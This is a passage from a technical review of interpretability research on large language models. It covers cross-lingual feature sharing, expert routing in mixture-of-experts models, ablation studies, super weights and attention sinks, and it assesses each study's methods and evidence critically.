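The best-known evidence that sharing grows with size comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a substitute with 30 million features for the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the Jaccard index of the two sets of active features, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, where the model has to handle the words of a particular language.

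The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The increase was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet, so the larger model does more than recognise similar spellings. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in training as well as size.

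Measured overlap also rises with the length of the text, according to preliminary results that Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates*. This could be an artefact, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to become active. They therefore compared single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, and that the two languages share more of that representation.

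Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds no features that respond to both a French and a German trigger in a model with one billion weights, but finds some in 13 of 27 layers of a model with eight billion. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features for toxic text overlap somewhat more across languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. But Wang and colleagues saw no clear trend in their four classes of neurons across BLOOMZ models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion weights. The studies that find more overlap in larger models all count features, while the BLOOMZ comparison counts neurons, which may explain part of the disagreement.

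More training can increase sharing even when the model's size stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares versions of the multilingual model BLOOM saved during training. The version trained on 341 billion tokens shared many more grammar features between languages than the version trained on 55 billion, though both did about equally well on the grammar test. Most of the increase was in languages that use the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features it did share detected punctuation or brackets, so a count of shared features can overstate how much grammar the languages share.

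Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models from several generations. For each language, they selected the neurons (single rows or columns of a weight matrix) whose removal would noticeably change a layer's output on every sentence in a sample. They called a neuron "shared" if they selected it for all six languages tested, and "exclusive" to a language if they selected it for that language but not for all six. An "exclusive" neuron can therefore serve up to five languages. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3% of the total, and so did the exclusive neurons of a single language.

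Among models of similar size, newer ones had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons. This ratio rose with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92 within groups of related models. However, one of the groups consists of just Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a high correlation is easy to get with three points.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each kind of neuron matters:

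importance ratio = (rise in perplexity without the shared neurons / their number) / (rise in perplexity without the exclusive neurons / their number)

A ratio of 1 means that shared and exclusive neurons matter equally, neuron for neuron. The ratio was about 1 in LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 models. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing equal numbers of random neurons barely changed perplexity.

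The control makes this stronger evidence for a core than the ratio of neuron counts. But perplexity rises extremely fast once a model breaks down, so a ratio of 1,000 may mean that the newer models cannot work at all without a few neurons. It does not mean that each shared neuron contributes 1,000 times as much.

### A language-neutral core or an English one?

A large overlap between languages does not prove that the shared units are language-neutral. Many models are trained mostly on English text. They might convert a French question into something close to English, work out the answer in that form, and then convert the answer into French. The units shared by all languages would then be the units for English.

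*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) supports this interpretation. It mainly uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at a middle layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence, the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers. The paper concludes that models make decisions about meaning in a space close to English, whatever the language of the prompt.

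How much English appears in a model's internal states depends on the method used to read them. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used three methods on the same states. The logit lens found the most English. A version with an extra correction for each layer favoured the language of the prompt, though this may be because it is trained to predict the model's final state. The third method groups states by language and matches each new state to the closest group. It found less English, and the languages mixed at earlier layers.

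A state can therefore yield an English word under the logit lens even if it does not resemble the states that English text produces. English dominance also varies by model. In a translation test without English, English words were strong competitors in Llama-2, weaker in the more multilingual Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. English dominance is thus partly a real property of some models and partly a result of the method.

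Interventions on the shared features also leave open whether every language goes through English. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" when asked in English, French or Chinese, and 20 of the 27 multilingual features that Lindsey and colleagues traced were active in all three cases. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. The languages must share this step, but the swap would also work if they all went through English.

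A more direct test is to train a model without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models with about 178 million weights on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. Another model learned only from French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal parts. For each feature, they computed p, the fraction of its activity that falls in each language, and then a multilingual score. For five languages it is:

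score = −Σ p log p / log 5

A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, 0.43 if it is equally active in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one.

In all these models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so shared representations in the middle layers do not require English. They do not seem to require translations either. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that Finnish-English models form them even with no translated text in their training data.

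English still affects what the languages share. As the proportion of English in the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. If they all depended on a core built for English, one would expect the overlap with English to be the highest. These models are very small, though, and a large model trained mostly on English may behave differently.

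Grammar provides another test because languages differ in how much their verbs change with the subject. Spanish verbs change with almost every subject, while English verbs in the present tense mostly change only with "he", "she" or "it". In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that determine the verb form in 29 languages, using models from five families. They ran the model on a prompt with one subject, replaced a single head's output with its output from a prompt with another subject, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb form. They repeated this for every head to map the important heads for each language, then compared the maps within each model.

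Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, and languages whose verbs do not change, such as Chinese, had less similar ones. English was in between. Its map was closer to those of the first group for "he" and "she", where the verb changes, than for other subjects. Languages with richer verb forms shared these heads more with each other than with English. This suggests that the heads mainly serve subject-verb agreement rather than English in particular, and that they are used in English when the verb has to change.

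*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that neurons linked to social bias are mostly separate across languages, with an overlap of 6.6% to 30.6% between pairs of languages, depending on the pair and the model. English and Chinese are among the pairs with more overlap, although the languages are unrelated. The paper suggests that models represent bias more similarly in languages with a lot of training text.

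English has its clearest advantage when the model produces output words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the multilingual features for "large" tend to raise the probability of the English word directly, while their effect on words in other languages depends more on additional features for producing a word in that language. They describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their own models, where a small number of features in the last layers are active on half or more of the tokens in one language. Replacing one language's features with another's made words in the second language much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes.

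## Experts in mixture-of-experts models: a standing committee and its critics

Each MLP block in a mixture-of-experts model, such as GPT-OSS-20B, is already divided into sub-networks called experts, whereas in an ordinary model researchers have to work out which neurons belong together. For every token, a small router picks a few experts in each block and gives each one a weight, so it seems easy to look up which experts a task uses.

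*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a "standing committee" of a few experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject, from mathematics to law. Later studies mostly found that the experts with a lot of weight are not the ones the model depends on.

### How a router chooses

The router computes one score per expert from the token's list of numbers. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights g. The layer then adds up the outputs of these experts:

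output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others do not run. A model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026, *Mixture-of-Experts*). In this example, the selected experts' weights are rescaled to add up to 1, as they are in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some models skip this rescaling. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open research model, the eight selected weights add up to only about 0.4 (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026, *What MoE Routing Controls*).

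A router can settle on a few favourites early in training, which leaves the other experts with nothing to learn from. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version:

penalty = Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/E)²

Here E is the number of experts and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over a batch of tokens. They prove that, for small scores, this penalty makes the router ignore whatever all the tokens share, because a shared element would push every token towards the same experts.

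But almost every token needs some of the same knowledge, such as basic grammar, and several experts might each end up learning it. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this with shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router chooses. They were meant to hold the common knowledge so that the other experts could specialise. A DeepSeek model therefore has a shared core by design, but it is not yet clear whether another one forms among the experts the router chooses.

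### How to find a committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues studied three models: OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 and also has two shared experts. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each layer, their method has five steps:

1. Run each question and record the routing weights at the last token of the prompt.
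2. Average each expert's weight over all the questions in a domain. This average is the expert's contribution index.
3. Rank the experts in each domain by this index. Experts outside the top k all get rank k + 1.
4. Keep the experts that make the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
5. Compute the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank, and keep those that are Pareto-optimal, so that no other candidate has both a better average rank and a steadier one.

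In a preliminary check, questions from the same domain also had more similar routing weights than questions from different domains. Two domains can therefore use the same experts with different weights.

The lists of top experts for different domains were almost the same, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains share about 7.5 of their eight top experts on average. Two random lists would have an index of 0.07.

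The committees had between one and five members. In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues present as representative, the committees had two to five members, and a committee of four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received the largest share of the routing weight, 70.5%.

The committee is only part of the shared core, however. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts rank in the top six in all nine domains, but the Pareto step discards two of them. In the first layer of OLMoE, one expert ranks first in every domain, with a variance of zero. No other expert can match that, so the committee has only one member, even if others also serve every domain.

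The method also guarantees small committees. Nine domains with eight places each make 72 places, and an expert must fill at least eight of them to qualify, so a committee can have at most nine members. This limit depends on k, the number of places per domain, which is 8 in both OLMoE and Qwen3, so it is the same for layers with 64 and 128 experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead take the stable size of the committees as a sign that they emerge naturally from sparse routing.

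### Most of the inequality comes from selecting k experts

The committees' shares of the routing weight look less impressive compared with an equal split. If the router always selected the same six experts and weighted them equally, any four of them would have 66.7% of the weight.

| Model and layer | Committee size / experts selected | Share of routing weight | Share under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
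| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 / 6 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 11 | 3 / 6 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 / 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, 2 | 3 / 8 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 / 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, 16 | 3 / 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3, 3 | 4 / 8 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, 33 | 5 / 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3, 46 | 3 / 8 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Most committees have only slightly more than an equal share of the weight. The paper also reports that an average committee member in DeepSeek's layer 19 gets 35.8 times as much weight as an average non-member. With six equally weighted experts, the ratio would be 30, because 58 of the 60 non-members would have no weight.

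The same problem affects the Gini coefficients, which Wang, Xu and colleagues describe as extreme. If the weight falls equally on the same k of E experts, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/E.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini under an equal split, 1 − k/E | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| Lowest reported Gini in any layer | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.941 |
| Reported Gini overall | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 |

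Qwen3 has the highest Gini coefficient, which Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger pools of experts make a small group more dominant. But its coefficient would also be the highest if the selected experts contributed equally, because it selects only 8 of 128. If each layer used exactly k experts throughout, the small excess in the last row would correspond to a Gini coefficient of only 0.14 to 0.17 among the selected experts, compared with 0.5 for exponentially distributed contributions.

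This argument depends on counting the weights of all unselected experts as zero. The paper's formula uses weights spread over all E experts, but several of its numbers suggest that the researchers kept only the top k weights first. No layer's Gini coefficient is below 1 − k/E, and the smallest share of experts in use in any layer is about 12% in OLMoE, 9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% in Qwen3, almost exactly k/E in each case. The committee of three in OLMoE's last layer also has 44% of the weight, more than the roughly 40% that all eight selected experts usually get before rescaling.

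The high Gini coefficients still confirm that the domains share experts. They are calculated from averages over all nine domains, so they would be much lower if each domain used its own experts. But they are weak evidence about whether a few of the selected experts dominate the rest.

### The last token of a multiple-choice question

The overlap could also come from the prompts. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If these did, the researchers compared the routing of the same token in the same position, even when one question was about algebra and another about contract law.

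Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that shared syntax may be one reason the committee forms. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar internal states get similar scores. In early layers, the state depends mostly on the token itself. In later layers, it may depend more on the model's next output, which on MMLU is always one of four letters. Both effects would favour the same experts in every domain.

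They also show that routing patterns depend heavily on whether one measures them while the model is reading or while it is writing. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model read them. The patterns diverged once it began to write its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers made the model less than 10% worse at predicting prompts, but much worse at predicting its answers. The similarity in routing between prompts seems to depend on the chat format, since it was weaker without the formatting and in a model that does not write out its reasoning.

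The format also matters at the level of neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared multiple-choice questions with writing tasks on the same kind of content in six models. The lists of top neurons for the two formats overlapped by 35% on average, while the lists for two samples of text in the same format overlapped by 61% for writing tasks and 67% for multiple-choice questions.

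Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web pages in ten languages, sorted into four language groups, and again found committees of one to four experts. They conclude that the committee does not depend on the multiple-choice format. But in the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 32 members on MMLU were also members on the web pages. Chance would produce about one match, so there is some continuity. The true overlap could be higher, because the Pareto step may drop an expert that the model uses heavily on both kinds of text. Even so, most committees seem specific to one kind of prompt.

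Membership also changes with the number of experts the model selects, so the committee is less stable than the word "standing" suggests. OLMoE normally selects eight experts. Only 39% of the original committee members remained when it selected six, 17% when it selected four, and fewer than 30% when it selected 12 or 16. An expert whose average rank is around three should still make the top six, so either the changed model routes tokens differently or the Pareto step is sensitive to small changes in rank.

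### What happens without the committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs these experts by removing the committee from one layer at a time and letting the remaining experts share its weight. The intact model answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly and gave no answer to 3%.

| Layer | Experts removed | Their share of routing weight | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
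| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% | 36% |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 5% | 37% |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 3% | 38% |

The effects are large, but the paper acknowledges that it has no comparison with random experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from losing these particular experts and how much from disturbing a layer at all. In layer 10, the mask removes only one of 64 experts. The result is possible, since some models have single "super experts" whose loss breaks them, but removing another frequently used expert would be an easy check.

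Removing more of the routing weight also doesn't necessarily do more damage. Removing one expert with 23.6% of the weight in layer 10 did more harm than removing four that together had 66.3% in layer 3. Depth may explain this, because accuracy is mostly lower when experts are removed from later layers.

With layer 26's committee removed, the model still answered 62% of the questions, but only about 5% of those answers were right. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model may have stopped answering in the required form, as BLOOMZ did without its all-shared neurons.

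### A pre-registered test on Command A+

In June 2026, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*) ran a more careful ablation test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion weights. The model selects 8 of 128 experts per layer and has one shared expert. They looked for experts that serve one subject or language, and also tested the experts that serve all subjects and languages.

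For each of six kinds of text, they picked the 16 experts whose use rises most on that text. They fixed these six "families" before removing any experts. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions:

- Removing it must harm its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts does. The limit is the mean of about ten random removals plus two standard deviations.
- The worst harm to any other kind of text must be at most a third of the harm to its own.

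The researchers applied the rule first to the measured effects and then, more strictly, to the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose, in natural-log units. For languages, the text came from Wikipedia articles that the researchers had not used to choose the families.

| Family | Rise on its own text | Limit from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere | Measured effects | Confidence intervals |
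|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | none given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family survived. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The result was the same in the original model and in the compressed version the researchers used for most of their work.

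The other results changed with the test. The Spanish family was selective on one set of passages, but on Wikipedia text, removing it also harmed Arabic. The mathematics family looked selective when the model was scored on how well it predicted a solution. When the model had to solve problems, removing that family lowered its score by 0.16 on a mathematics test and by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Removing the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of coding problems but had no measurable effect on whether it solved them.

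The samples were small: 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming problems and 80 questions from MMLU-Pro. The prediction tests used 80 to 150 items per family. The strict rule fails a family when the data are too noisy to decide, so "Fail" does not always mean that the family serves many kinds of text. Mathematics, for instance, passes comfortably on the measured effects, and a larger sample might confirm it.

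Another problem is that each family appears to be a set of 16 expert numbers that the researchers masked in every layer. The paper says, for example, that the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86, without naming a layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next. If the families do work this way, each one mixes experts that serve the language with others that merely share their numbers, and a test that chose experts separately in each layer might find more modules.

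As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues applied the same routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The expert lists for two languages had a Jaccard index of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 and 0.40. The analysis can therefore detect separate families of experts in routing, although the control does not show that those families would also pass the ablation test.

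Qwen3-30B-A3B is also one of the models in which Wang, Xu and colleagues found the same experts in every domain. Both results can be right, because all nine of their domains came from one multiple-choice exam, while the control compared different languages and tasks.

### Routing weight and causal importance

Command A+ also has no dominant committee. About 64 of its 128 experts take 62% of the routing weight, compared with 50% under an even split. This is expected, because load balancing is meant to even out expert use over many different tokens. If four experts took 70% of the weight on all text, the balancing would have failed. Four experts can take that much at the last token of an exam question, because such tokens are a tiny part of the training data. If the analysis did combine experts with the same number in different layers, that would also flatten the distribution.

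Salomone and colleagues then removed up to 32 of the experts that the different kinds of text shared most. The score on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 0.11, with no sudden collapse. The test used 80 questions, so the real loss could be close to zero or twice as large. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that widely used experts are indispensable to a model.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, June 2026) is the most direct test of this idea. It audits four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average weight when selected, the size of its output and how much its activity varies. The audit covers five layers each in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, giving 60 combinations of statistic, model and layer.

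For each combination, they chose 200 tokens. At each token, they removed the expert with the highest value of the statistic among those the router had selected, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Then they restored that expert and did the same with the one with the lowest value. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the one with the highest value should worsen the prediction more.

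It did not do so reliably in any of the 60 combinations. The largest effect was less than 0.23 standard deviations, and the direction varied from layer to layer. An expert's average popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs it for a particular token.

A weak relation could still exist. With 200 tokens and a strict threshold, the audit would miss a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations more than half the time. Engmann and colleagues argue that their test was sensitive enough, because the router's weight for the individual token did predict harm in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231 (p = 0.0013). But a second test of that effect gave p = 0.019, which misses the threshold of 0.01 for this comparison. They had dismissed a very similar effect of 0.222 for one of the four statistics because it failed the same test.

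The audit also compares only experts that the router has selected, so a frequently selected expert could still matter more over a whole text than one that rarely runs.

Another experiment helps explain why the statistics fail. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight selected experts at one token in one of OLMoE's first ten layers, the average loss rose by at most 0.083, a 9% rise in perplexity. If losing seven experts makes so little difference, no statistic can do much to identify the important one. In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431 on average but by less than 0.02 for the typical token, because a minority of tokens accounted for nearly all of the increase.

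Experts can still have distinct effects. Athmaram and colleagues identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to use for words about religion, and forced the model to use them on neutral text. Giving them a weight typical of a top-ranked expert made words about religion 3.45 times as likely, while random experts had no such effect. But when the model used one of these experts without being forced to, removing it did not reliably worsen predictions about religion more than removing a similar expert did, perhaps because the other experts may compensate.

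Results from other models are mixed. *MoE Lens* (2026) finds that in DeepSeekMoE the top-ranked expert alone gives nearly the same next-word prediction as all six selected experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one top-ranked expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. So one expert can strongly affect a prediction, even if average routing weights do not show which predictions it affects.

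### Specialists in small tasks

Experts may divide the work more finely than by subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

They collected the texts on which each expert has the largest effect on the residual stream, measured by its routing weight times the size of its output. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of what each expert does. A scoring model then used each description to distinguish texts that activate the expert from texts that activate others in the same layer. For most of the hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3, the descriptions scored above 0.8 out of a perfect 1. One expert in OLMoE completes the names of chemicals, and another fills in the rules of role-playing games.

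To test whether the descriptions predict anything new, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write 20 test sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE, based only on the descriptions, and checked the sentences by hand. The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that most raised the score of the expected word. On sentences meant for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they came from. But the researchers calculated the experts' contributions without removing any experts, so the model might have predicted the word without them. The descriptions also rely on each expert's strongest examples and may miss much of what the expert does on other text.

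Their other evidence that experts are narrow is weaker. They sorted the vocabulary into groups of similar words, varying the number of groups from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far each expert's preferred words differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But merging small groups into larger ones can only hide differences, so even an expert for all of biology would score at least as high with smaller groups, which means that only the size of the increase supports the claim.

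Studies disagree about whether experts specialize in whole subjects. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report evidence for such experts in ten models, while *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that most experts receive a similar mix of tokens from every source in a large collection of text. Narrower specialization would explain the disagreement. *RouterInterp* suggests that each expert handles many small topics scattered across the sources, so the differences between topics average out.

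The standing committee may consist of narrow specialists. Choosing one of four letters to answer a multiple-choice question, for example, is a narrow task that is the same in law and chemistry. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activate committee members, though they counted a word if it activated an expert in as few as three of the nine domains. They conclude that the committee handles logic and grammar, but experts that specialise in these words would produce the same pattern.

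Zhou and colleagues give a more complete account by examining individual neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, and kept the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The score measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not its causal effect, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a ranking by activity.

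Each domain's neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains. But between 13% and 23% of experts held most of the neurons that only one domain used, and the router sent more of that domain's tokens to them. An expert can therefore partly specialize in one domain and still process others. As with MLP blocks, two domains that share an expert may use different neurons inside it.

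## A few units whose removal breaks the whole model

Models can often work without the experts that receive a lot of routing weight. But removing a few particular experts, neurons or even single weights makes many models produce gibberish. Every task depends on these units, which makes them extreme candidates for a shared core. It is less clear whether they do any of the computation that solves the tasks.

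### A single weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other large weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word. Without that weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

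Yu and colleagues found one to six of these "super weights" in each model they list, all in MLP blocks and mostly in early layers. Each is one entry in a neuron's output vector, so it controls how much that neuron adds to one number in the residual stream.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they used published super weight positions. In five other models, they removed the largest weights, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But a super weight need not be among the very largest weights, since Yu and colleagues had removed weights larger than the super weight from Llama-7B with little harm. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had also searched one of those five other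 models, Llama-3.2-1B, for extreme activations. They found four super weights, whose removal made the model repeat meaningless fragments. Subramanian and colleagues therefore probably saw no effect because of how they searched for super weights.

### Super experts

Su and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models. They ran text through each model and recorded the largest absolute number in every expert's output. An expert counts as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

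- Its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts.
- That output is more than a tenth of the highest value for any expert.
- The expert is in a layer where extreme values build up in the stream.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reach 744, 540 and 430, while the next highest reaches only 63.5, so the exact cut-offs hardly affect the count. The count for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, is less certain because its tenth-highest value, 67.0, is close to the cut-off of 61.6.

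| Model | Super experts | Perplexity, intact | Without super experts | Without as many random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 |

Removing random experts from the same layers did just as little harm. Some experts in the last layers also have extreme outputs, but removing three of them from Qwen3 raised perplexity only to 8.71, so an extreme output alone does not make an expert essential.

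Removing random experts is a weaker control for DeepSeek-R1. Five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token, while nearly all randomly chosen experts run on only a few tokens. Removing other shared experts would be a fairer comparison.

The reasoning models did far worse than their perplexity suggests. DeepSeek-R1's average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, and Qwen3's score in reasoning mode fell from 69.4% to 4.0%. On one set of mathematics problems, both models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. Su and colleagues conclude that the models entirely lose their ability to reason.

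Answer length may matter as much as reasoning. With Qwen3's reasoning mode off, removing its super experts lowered its score on easy science questions only from 79.5% to 76.1%. Its score on mathematical word problems, which require a written solution, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Small errors can accumulate over a long answer, so a model that is only slightly worse at predicting each token may still fail to finish a solution.

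The super experts were the same for English web pages, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code. They were also the same in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to one trained for reasoning.

### From extreme activations to attention sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a few extreme numbers affect the whole model. They studied ordinary Llama and Qwen models, but Su and colleagues found much the same process in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It usually begins with the first token of a text:

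1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an early attention block treats it the same way in every text. This moves its list of numbers towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP block responds strongly to that direction and adds huge values to a few channels, which are fixed positions in the list. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router sends the first token to a super expert in each of three successive layers, and the values build up.
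3. The following layers add much smaller numbers, so the extreme values remain until a late layer cancels them.
4. Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's list to a fixed length. For example, (1, −1, 1, 1000) becomes about (0.002, −0.002, 0.002, 2). The extreme value dominates, and the information about the token itself almost disappears.
5. The first token therefore looks nearly the same to the attention heads in every text. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match it closely, so it receives most of the attention.

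The first token is then an attention sink, like the start marker in Llama-3.2-3B. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. When it has nothing useful to copy, it can attend to the sink, which adds little to the head's output because the values copied from there are very small.

When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts from Qwen3, the extreme activations disappeared and the first token lost about 90% of the attention it had received. That attention must go to other tokens, so heads that would have added almost nothing now add unneeded information to the residual stream.

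Researchers still disagree about the second step. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the extreme values emerge abruptly in one layer, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B they build up over three layers. In their explanation for Llama 2, Sun and colleagues assume that a nonlinear function in the MLP block barely changes its input. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), this assumption holds in only a few models, and a single channel of the block's input switches on the extreme values.

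The role of the first token also explains why the super experts are so stable across subjects. This token comes before the rest of the text, so it activates the same experts whether mathematics or code follows. Which token comes first hardly matters either, since at least 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme activations when placed first in the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested. The super experts' stability is therefore not evidence that they do something useful for each subject.

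### Critical neurons in 21 dense models

Dense models, which don't use a mixture of experts, can be just as fragile. Qin, Yu and colleagues tested 21 of them in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025). The models had 0.5 to 72 billion weights and came from the Llama-3, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families and a set of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

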